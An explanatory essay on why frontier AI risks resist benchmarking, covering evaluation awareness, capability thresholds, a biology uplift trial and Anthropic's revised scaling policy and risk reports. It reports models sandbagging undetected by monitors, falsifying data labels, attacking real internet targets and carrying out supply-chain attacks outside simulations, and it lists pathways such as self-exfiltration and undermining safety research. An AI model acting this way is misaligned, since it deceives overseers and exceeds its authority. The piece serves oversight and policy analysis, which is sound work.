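# Evaluating and releasing frontier AI when a risk cannot be benchmarked

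## What makes an AI risk impossible to benchmark?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Before a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases one, its staff and a few outside organisations test it, and the results strongly influence the decision to release. This works fairly well for some dangers, but for others nobody has a test whose score rises and falls with the danger, and the developer has to decide without one.

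A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used for comparing models. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or guiding work on a pathogen. Some of these evaluations are benchmarks, while in others specialists probe a model for days and write up what they got it to do. Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a policy for assessing and responding to severe risks. A framework typically sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol models, covers capabilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in AI self-improvement (the use of AI to speed up AI research).

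### From a score to an estimate of harm

An evaluation measures performance on tasks, and assessors have to infer the risk of harm from the score. They first take the score as a sign of a capability. They then place that capability in a threat model, a stated chain of steps by which an AI system could lead to a particular harm. For example, someone with a little training in biology asks a model for help, the model supplies what that person lacked, the person produces a pathogen, and the pathogen spreads. Finally, the assessors estimate the probability and size of the harm by judging how many people would try this, how often they would fail, and how many others would suffer if one succeeded. Throughout, they use something measurable as a proxy for something nobody can measure directly, so the score matters only as far as the proxy tracks the danger.

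Barnett and Thiergart (2024) examined this reasoning in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. They grant that completing a task shows a model can do at least that much. But the result is a poor guide to performance outside the test. If a model correctly answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard set, testers can expect about 60% on further questions from the same set, but the problems real attackers work on don't come from that set.

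A model's failure on a benchmark proves even less. On CyberSecEval 2, which tests whether models can find and exploit software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one common type of memory error. Researchers on the Naptime project then gave the same model a better working procedure, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them over several. The first score had understated what the model could do by a factor of fourteen or more.

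To forecast what the next model can do, safety frameworks also rely on milder "precursor" abilities appearing before the dangerous ones, early enough for someone to notice. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap may be shorter than the interval between tests, and that a single cause could produce both abilities at once. They conclude that no amount of such testing can establish an upper limit on what a model can do. That is logically correct, but testing can still provide partial evidence. Barnett and Thiergart accept that when the concern is misuse by people, testers who could get more out of a model than any attacker could would learn a good deal from failing to elicit a dangerous ability.

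Inferring real-world risk from a test result takes the fewest steps in cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with a reviewed security design and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it with their cyber safeguards switched off. This shows what the models can do, though a member of the public would also face those safeguards. Even so, a model that finds its own way into a realistic network has already done much of what an attacker would want from it.

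### Where the inference breaks

Insurers can price house fires because they can count fires and houses to calculate how often fires happen, which is called the base rate. A harm that has never happened has no base rate. The clearest example is loss of control, in which people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety lab Apollo Research, found no agreement on what counts as loss of control. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would include a system that behaves contrary to its instructions, while the International AI Safety Report reserves the term for cases with no clear path back to control. Such events are common under the bill's definition, but none has occurred under the International AI Safety Report's. Stix and colleagues took twelve scenarios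 from the literature and placed them by severity and by how hard each would be to interrupt, with human extinction at the far end. They did not estimate how likely any of the scenarios is, which seems right because the scenarios are not observations from which a frequency could be calculated.

In biology, written tests are a weak measure of practical ability. A person can answer questions about a laboratory procedure correctly and still fail at the bench, because cultures get contaminated and much of the skill is manual. OpenAI has tried to test something closer to the practical work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes an account of one exercise, in which Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own. The task was to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check of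 the results. This improves on a written quiz, but it still uses a simulation in place of a laboratory and harmless organisms in place of dangerous ones. With time and money, evaluators could replace the simulation with real laboratory work, but they would have to keep the harmless organisms because the full test would mean making the weapon.

### Evaluation awareness

A test also loses its value if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being evaluated. Nolan's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, told safety researchers in 2025 that it would prefer "if we were just honest about what's happening".

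Later models show the pattern in a large share of their samples. Apollo had three days to test a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes the findings. With both models set to very high reasoning effort, 41.1% of Astra's samples contained written reasoning about being under evaluation, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. These figures count only what the models wrote out, so the true rates may be higher. In November 2026, OpenAI reported still more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

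This makes good results harder to trust. In one simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This roughly two-hundredfold drop could reflect a real improvement, or it could mean that the model behaves better when it thinks it is being watched. Apollo said the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, citing the awareness rates and the short time for testing.

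The same doubt applies to bad results. When AISI gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges inside a simulation, the model attacked internet targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 samples when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Its reasoning often mentioned that the setting might be simulated. AISI pointed out that if the model attacks only when it has correctly recognized a simulation, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. But evaluators can't dismiss the result, because in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then overstepped their limits.

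The worry also applies to tests of ability. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag, or deliberately underperform in an evaluation, without the company's monitors detecting it. OpenAI had instructed the model to try, so the finding leaves open whether it ever does this unprompted. Running the same tests for longer would not help much, because each new result would have the same competing explanations.

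### Harm outside any one model's outputs

Suppose that a bank, a ministry and a newspaper each hand more of their decisions to AI because it is cheaper and does the work well. Every output might pass every safety test, yet after some years all three institutions might depend far less on the people they serve. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that incremental AI development could lead to an existential catastrophe in this way, by slowly eroding human influence over the main systems of society. This could happen without any model turning hostile or any single leap in capability. Testing one model before its release cannot measure how far people still steer their economies and governments. Nor can it measure concentration of power, which depends on who owns and directs the AI systems and on whether anyone can check them.

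Researchers dispute the mechanism. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques this account and a related one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It says such scenarios assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. If progress stalls, or if voters and institutions push back, the loss of power might stop. Without agreement on the steps from cause to harm, testers do not know which step to test. Stix and colleagues excluded human disempowerment from their study because of its "uncertain nature".

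### Threats that nobody has listed

Testers can only test for risks they have thought of. Barnett and Thiergart imagine a language model, also trained on genomic data, that spots a biological threat no human has considered. Nobody can give a current example of a threat that no one has thought of, but some recent incidents come close. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI described cases in which AI systems that had been told only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation attacked real targets outside it. Some carried out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on. People had feared for decades that an AI system might exceed its instructions, but the tests for this particular behaviour came after the incidents.

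OpenAI built one such proxy test after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test gave models a difficult or impossible task and recorded whether they went beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. AISI built another test, in which other language models simulated the whole scenario, and found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests therefore rank the models in opposite order. Both results can be true because the set-ups differ, but naming a threat is evidently not enough to find a proxy that tracks it.

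OpenAI has also looked for a proxy for threats it cannot specify. Turner quotes its description of EUREKA-Bench, which grades how accurate and novel a model's methods are on prediction problems in computational biology. OpenAI reasons that open-ended scientific creativity could lead to dangerous lines of research "that are hard to anticipate". A high score would be a reason for concern, but it would not show which threats to guard against.

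### Not yet measured, or not measurable in time

More effort would close some of these gaps, and a release decision should treat those differently from gaps that no effort could close before the decision is due. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the testers found that an early variant with its outer layer of filters switched off rarely refused requests for help evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every such request in the test. Someone had identified the threat and built a test for it, and the result came early enough for OpenAI to change the model before release.

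Other ways to assess such a risk take longer. A trial in which volunteers attempt harmless laboratory work with and without a model's help takes months to organise, and Apollo would have benefited from more than three days. A developer that cares enough about the risk can postpone the release until the results are available.

Postponing the decision does little for gradual disempowerment, because the evidence would accumulate only as many organisations adopted many models, and the harm would accumulate at the same time. For loss of control, it is unclear even when the decision must be made. Barnett and Thiergart note that training a powerful misaligned model, one whose goals conflict with what its developers intended, and using it internally could itself cause a loss of control. An evaluation after training might then come too late, however good it was. Evaluation awareness is harder to classify.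 Researchers may yet learn to distinguish a model's ordinary conduct from its conduct under test, but a developer releasing a model next month cannot count on that.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Economists and planners have older names for these conditions. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. A decision-maker faces risk when the probability of each possible outcome is known, as in roulette, and uncertainty when the probabilities are unknown or do not exist. *AI under great uncertainty* (Nordström, 2021) applies this distinction to public policy on AI. It also describes a worse condition, "great" uncertainty, in which the decision-maker may not know the possible outcomes, the options or the boundaries of the problem.

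Nordström draws on a classification by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which factual uncertainty concerns the state of the world and possibilistic uncertainty concerns what could happen at all. New facts may resolve factual uncertainty but leave possibilistic uncertainty unchanged. For example, a benchmark result can reduce uncertainty about how well a model performs a known task, but it does not reduce uncertainty about what thousands of users and other AI systems might do with that ability.

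A related term is "deep uncertainty", which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, a US research institute, defined for planners in their 2003 book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Uncertainty is deep when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to outcomes, how probable the outcomes are, or how to value them. If one expert were fully confident that the chance of a disaster was one in a thousand, another were fully confident that it was one in three, and no test could settle the matter, a decision-maker would face deep uncertainty even though neither expert felt uncertain.

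Planners in climate, water and defence had to deal with this condition first because they commit large sums long before the facts are known. A reservoir lasts for generations, but the river that fills it depends on a climate that past records no longer describe and on emissions that governments have yet to decide. Defence ministries order ships and aircraft to serve for decades against opponents who will adapt to them. Planners could not run a trial or wait to see what happened, so they began to test their plans against many possible futures instead of one forecast. Sacramento's regional planners, for example, tested their 2016 transport plan against 10,000 futures that varied in fuel prices, employment and driving habits.

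## What do developers and regulators do now when tests cannot settle the question?

Frontier developers first relied on capability thresholds, a simpler approach than planning for many futures. Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and twelve companies have now published one.

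### The original rule

Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Most models of the time needed only ASL-2. A model that passed a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, required the stricter ASL-3. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund (2026) interpret this as implying a pause if the safeguards were not ready in time. They also point to a footnote that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

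Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had hoped this design would put pressure on its own staff and encourage rivals to follow. It also expected the thresholds to create agreement, because once a model could support the production of a biological weapon from start to finish, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act too. Anthropic left ASL-4 and the levels above it largely undefined, planning to fill them in when it knew more about the models that would need them.

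All of this assumed that someone could tell which side of a threshold a model was on.

### The biology decisions of 2025

The assumption failed with Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. The relevant threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed ASL-3 protections, but the company had begun preparing them because it expected that a coming model might.

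Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but it could no longer show that the risk was low. It therefore applied a stricter standard than it was sure it needed, as the RSP allowed, and said it might remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed that the model fell short of the threshold. The protections included classifiers, which are separate models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers. They also included stronger security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief with the weights could run the model without any screening.

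OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on its own computer. OpenAI treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level at which its framework requires safeguards before release. In the system card, OpenAI called this classification precautionary and acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

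Both companies therefore took precautions because they could not show that a model was safe, without waiting for proof that it was dangerous. These precautions were tolerable because classifiers aimed at a narrow set of weapons-related requests inconvenience some legitimate biologists but still let the company sell the model to everyone else. Stopping the release altogether would have been a much harder decision on the same evidence.

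### A trial in a real laboratory

By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, as a co-author of the trial described below recalled in a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. But nobody knew whether a beginner with such a model could do laboratory work that they could not have done otherwise, and more quiz questions would not have settled that.

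Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had supported an extensive laboratory trial and that the results remained ambiguous. It did not name the trial, but it may have meant the largest published one, which fits the description and whose funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic belongs. For that trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers.

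Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff gave them safety training and goals but no protocols, and did not tell them which materials to choose. The five tasks together modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

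Before the results were out, the team and a panel of outside forecasters predicted the completion rates. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Completed all three core tasks | With AI models | Internet only |
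|---|---|---|
| Trial team's planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecasters' and experts' prediction | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

Almost everyone failed, with or without a model. The result surprised most of the experts, and some lowered their estimates of the current risk. But nine successes are too few to measure the models' effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with the models cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters or more than doubling them. Hong and colleagues calculated that, at such a low completion rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

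Other measures suggested a modest benefit. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the group with AI models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with AI models also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The researchers then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

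The trial's results are also open to dispute because of how people used the models. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single model, which suggests that watching someone handle cells teaches things that text does not. But 40% of those with models never uploaded a photograph of their work for advice. People with more practice might have got more help from the same models, although heavier use did not predict success in this trial. The trial also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate steps into one project, and was not designed to measure how much a model would help trained biologists.

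The models in the paper were out of date when it appeared in February 2026, as four new frontier models had come out while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work, whereas companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Writing for METR, the co-author proposed running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker benchmarks mean anything, and building safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. This plan would work only where a company can reverse its decision. A company can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall weights it has published.

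### Between "not shown safe" and "shown dangerous"

Anthropic called this situation a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that it was high.

More than nine months after activating ASL-3, and despite the effort put into a randomised trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence of high risk. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the RSP, concluded that he and others had been wrong to picture a single danger threshold. The original design would have worked only if a model crossed that threshold early enough that companies could still avoid imposing serious risk, yet late enough that the evidence would persuade governments to act. He now expects developers to spend a long time unable either to show that their models are safe or to convince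 the world that they are dangerous. He thinks a company that stopped on its own during that time would probably appear to be raising a false alarm, while its competitors carried on.

Karnofsky also argued that strict thresholds can corrupt the assessments of whether they have been crossed. If declaring a threshold crossed would force a company to stop, its staff have a strong reason to conclude that it has not been crossed. He said he had felt this pressure at Anthropic, though he did not think it had led to unreasonable decisions.

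The biology case supports his view of how wide the gap is, because even a well-run trial, larger than any before it, did not settle the argument. It gives less support to his view of what to do about the gap, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both found a workable response to the ambiguity in 2025, which was to act as if the threshold had been crossed. That response later became more demanding. At the higher levels, the old policy pointed towards security strong enough to keep out state-backed attackers, and Anthropic thought it might be impossible to achieve this alone without halting development.

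By then, the same difficulty also affected a second threshold, Anthropic's AI R&D-4, which a model crossed if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments more subjective than it would like. Because of this difficulty, Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for each new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

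### Arguments in place of fixed levels

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, keeps the structure of that February rewrite. It still lists capability thresholds, but for each one it separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. The industry list is more demanding, and Anthropic does not commit to following it unilaterally. Anthropic attributes this to a collective-action problem in which careless developers would set the pace of development if careful ones stopped.

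Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations no longer prescribe a level of safeguards for each threshold. A developer should instead make "a strong argument" that, for example, individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its models or stealing them. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify which evaluations would show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. It concedes that companies may have very different ideas of a good argument.

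Anthropic explains its reasoning in Risk Reports, published every three to six months, which cover its public models and some used only internally. Each report must contain a risk-benefit determination, which explains whether and why the benefits justify the identified risks. A model can therefore go ahead without anyone first showing that its risk is below a fixed level. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision.

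Anthropic may also reason about marginal risk, the risk its models add to the risk other companies' models already pose. If an attacker could get the same help from a competitor, withholding a model would protect few people. But every company can reason this way at once, and many small additions can make a large total. Anthropic has put some checks on the argument. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to proceed, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of Anthropic's directors, must both approve the report.

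Outsiders have a narrower role. Anthropic must obtain a public review by an independent expert only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information readers need to judge its conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automating AI research. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request a review at other times. Reviewers have 30 days to comment on a nearly complete version of the report, and their comments may arrive after the company has made its decision.

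Later versions also lowered the level of harm that counts as dangerous. In February, the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons referred to damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The current text, revised in May, refers to weapons with consequences comparable to the pandemic's or worse. Anthropic said the revision was meant to track the threat more closely.

### Do flexible rules invite rationalisation?

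Critics accept that the old thresholds were ambiguous but think the new policy gives a company too much freedom to believe what suits it. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a developer can always produce a safety argument that convinces itself if the release matters enough to it. He objected that Anthropic judges its own arguments, can change the policy at any time, and doesn't have to complete any part of the Risk Report process before a model is released. He also asked readers who trust Anthropic whether they would also trust every one of its competitors.

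Williams and Freund had a similar first reaction but then became more favourable. They still thought that dropping the implied pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they described the company as "grading its own homework". But they had doubted that it would ever pause, and they preferred that it be open about its limits rather than make a promise it would not keep. They noted that the old escape clause also tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk.

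Karnofsky replied to this criticism that rigid promises are also dangerous, because people make them before they understand the situation. A bad promise can divert safety staff from more useful work or encourage a company to meet the wording but miss the purpose. He thought the old commitments had worked best where the target was difficult but achievable, as with the classifiers. He doubted Anthropic would have made them so robust without the RSP. He hopes that public goals and the embarrassment of missing them will keep up the pressure.

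The little evidence available supports part of each position. A May review by METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk was very low. The argument had convinced the company but not a qualified outsider, as Mowshowitz had feared. Yet METR would have had less reasoning to criticise under a policy that only required Anthropic to determine whether a model had crossed a threshold. The review had no power to stop anything, so its effect depends on how much Anthropic, its customers and its regulators care about a bad review.

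### A threshold met in expectation

In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold for automated AI research. Under the policy, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company does not think is close. It is also met if the company "observe[s] or expect[s]" AI progress at double the earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

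Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. Progress multiplies, so if better algorithms and more computing power would normally make an AI developer's effective resources nine times larger in a year, a doubled rate would make them 81 times larger.

In its Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. The gap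 of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate, so even applying a numerical threshold required judgement.

On the same day, METR published a broader estimate, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on extensive access to internal data. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research. AP (2026) described this as development running at around twice the speed of a year earlier. But much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

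Five days later, on November 10, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its planned share sale to say it had determined that it met the threshold. It said this was "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, but that this assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card assessed a single model, while the prospectus described the direction of the company's research.

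A good reason to act on expectations here is that a benchmark trend shows faster progress only after the research behind it has happened. Anthropic had admitted in an earlier amendment that it recognized a significant acceleration only afterwards, and waiting for a clear measurement would repeat that mistake. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Zinner points out that the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and that METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen.

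The declaration also has less definite consequences than it would have had under the old policy. Anthropic had promised then that, even at the lower AI R&D-4 threshold, it would produce an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. Now it plans to keep and analyse comprehensive logs of its AI development, carry out ambitious security research and test its models' alignment systematically. It said it was still evaluating the implications of the declaration. It is unclear from the policy whether Anthropic must obtain an external review, because that duty depends on a model that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic declared the threshold met without naming such a model.

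### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the regulators

Google DeepMind has kept more of the original structure. It sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. According to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), when a model reaches one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case before launching it externally. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For advanced AI-research abilities, the company extended this review to large-scale internal use, where a misaligned model could do damage before release.

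On April 17, 2026, the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains to identify and assess less extreme risks sooner. These lower thresholds give staff more time to prepare when a danger grows gradually along with an ability they can test. They don't help with a danger that no capability test tracks, because detecting the lower level also requires a test.

OpenAI's framework sets five conditions for the risks it tracks most closely: they must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existed before, and either sudden or irreversible. Requiring risks to be measurable makes sense for a system of thresholds, since a company cannot act on a threshold if it cannot tell when a model has crossed it. But this also means that a severe and plausible danger can be left off the list because nobody has found a good proxy for it. The treatment of ChatGPT agent shows that OpenAI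 will act on unclear results within a category it already tracks, but not whether it would act on a danger outside those categories.

European regulators have left more room for judgement. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk they identify, though the estimate may be qualitative, such as "unlikely" combined with "high impact". For four named risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation), they must also define measurable tiers, based mainly on capabilities. For other risks, they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. They must leave a safety margin for the uncertainty in their assessments and safeguards, and may proceed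 only if they judge the risks acceptable. A developer without numbers must therefore still decide whether to proceed and justify its decision. It also chooses how much risk is acceptable, subject to scrutiny by the EU's AI Office.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for breaking it. The fines give developers' promises some force, but they may also lead cautious legal departments to make fewer promises or vaguer ones.

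### What the frameworks leave out

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) from the non-profit SaferAI assessed how much companies commit to in their published safety frameworks. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. Each framework received between 0 and 100% on each criterion, and firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". One or two researchers gave the initial scores, and others reviewed them for consistency.

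Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%. The benchmark was deliberately demanding, since the older industries had decades to develop their practices. A more useful comparison is with what AI companies already do. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 51% overall, with 75% in governance but only 28% in risk analysis. Companies can copy the audit committees and risk officers that banks use, but nobody has a mature method for estimating the risks of frontier AI.

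The scores have limits. Stelling and colleagues judged only whether a document contained a commitment, so a company could score well with a badly designed process or poorly with a good one that it kept private. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. The study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which predates the rewrite.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, the maximum risk they are willing to accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying what would count. A clear limit matters most when test results are ambiguous, because a company that hasn't set one beforehand has nothing to compare the results with, and outsiders can't tell whether its standards have slipped.

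Every company scored between 0 and 10% on finding previously unknown risks. Most frameworks covered two to four familiar categories, and few explained why they left others out. Cohere, a Canadian developer, did explain why it excluded autonomous and self-replicating AI. It said that studies of whether such abilities would arise and cause harm were methodologically immature and often lacked a clear threat model. By that standard, a risk stays off the list for as long as researchers understand it poorly. Amazon and G42 mentioned that adversarial testing might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging" ones, but no company described a process for finding kinds of risk it had not already named.

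## Can a risk report rate threats that nobody has listed?

A company with no process for finding new kinds of risk can still try to estimate how much danger lies outside its list. Anthropic tried this in its August 2026 *Risk Report*, one of the periodic reports its policy requires. The report covers misaligned models, AI-driven acceleration of research, and chemical and biological weapons. On misalignment, it presents a formal argument in eight numbered claims about Anthropic's strongest models as of July 15, which were Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model that only Anthropic's staff use.

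### The sum and its parts

Anthropic defines the risk as the expected total catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that its safeguards fail to prevent. Expected harm is calculated by multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability and adding the results. A computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for the model. Internal scheming counts even when the model writes something harmless.

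The total has three parts. Let *L* be the risk from misalignment that arises by itself and does harm through a pathway on Anthropic's list, *U* the risk from such misalignment through any other pathway, and *E* the risk from misalignment that someone engineers on purpose. Then

*R* = *L* + *U* + *E*

The list has eight pathways. A model might do safety research half-heartedly, or actively undermine it. It might plant flaws in code or training data to help future misaligned models. It might copy itself out of the company, or keep running inside it without permission. It might also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

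Anthropic then divides *L* by the kind of misalignment. Known misalignment is the kind it has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment is pervasive if it would appear across a broad range of inputs, where training or testing ought to reveal it, and context-dependent if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. Each kind has a probability of occurring (*p*), an expected harm if it occurs (*h*) and a fraction of that harm left unmitigated (*f*):

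*L* = *p*₁*h*₁*f*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂*f*₂ + *p*₃*h*₃*f*₃

| Kind of misalignment | Probability (*p*) | Harm if it occurs (*h*) | Fraction unmitigated (*f*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Known | High | Low | Low |
| 2. Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| 3. Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Low, rated jointly with harm | Low, rated jointly with probability | Low |

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz calls these steps accounting identities. The equations do hold for any values, provided *f* gives more weight to larger harms, so the result depends entirely on the ratings.

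The harm term contains another probability that nobody has measured, the likelihood of some later global catastrophe. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) gives a rise of 50% or more in that likelihood as its example of a very large impact.

### Tests, experience and judgement

The high rating for known misalignment is based on misbehaviour Anthropic has seen in its models. Rating the resulting harm as low takes more judgement. Anthropic thinks the models overstep to finish the tasks people give them, and it has seen no evidence that they pursue hidden aims.

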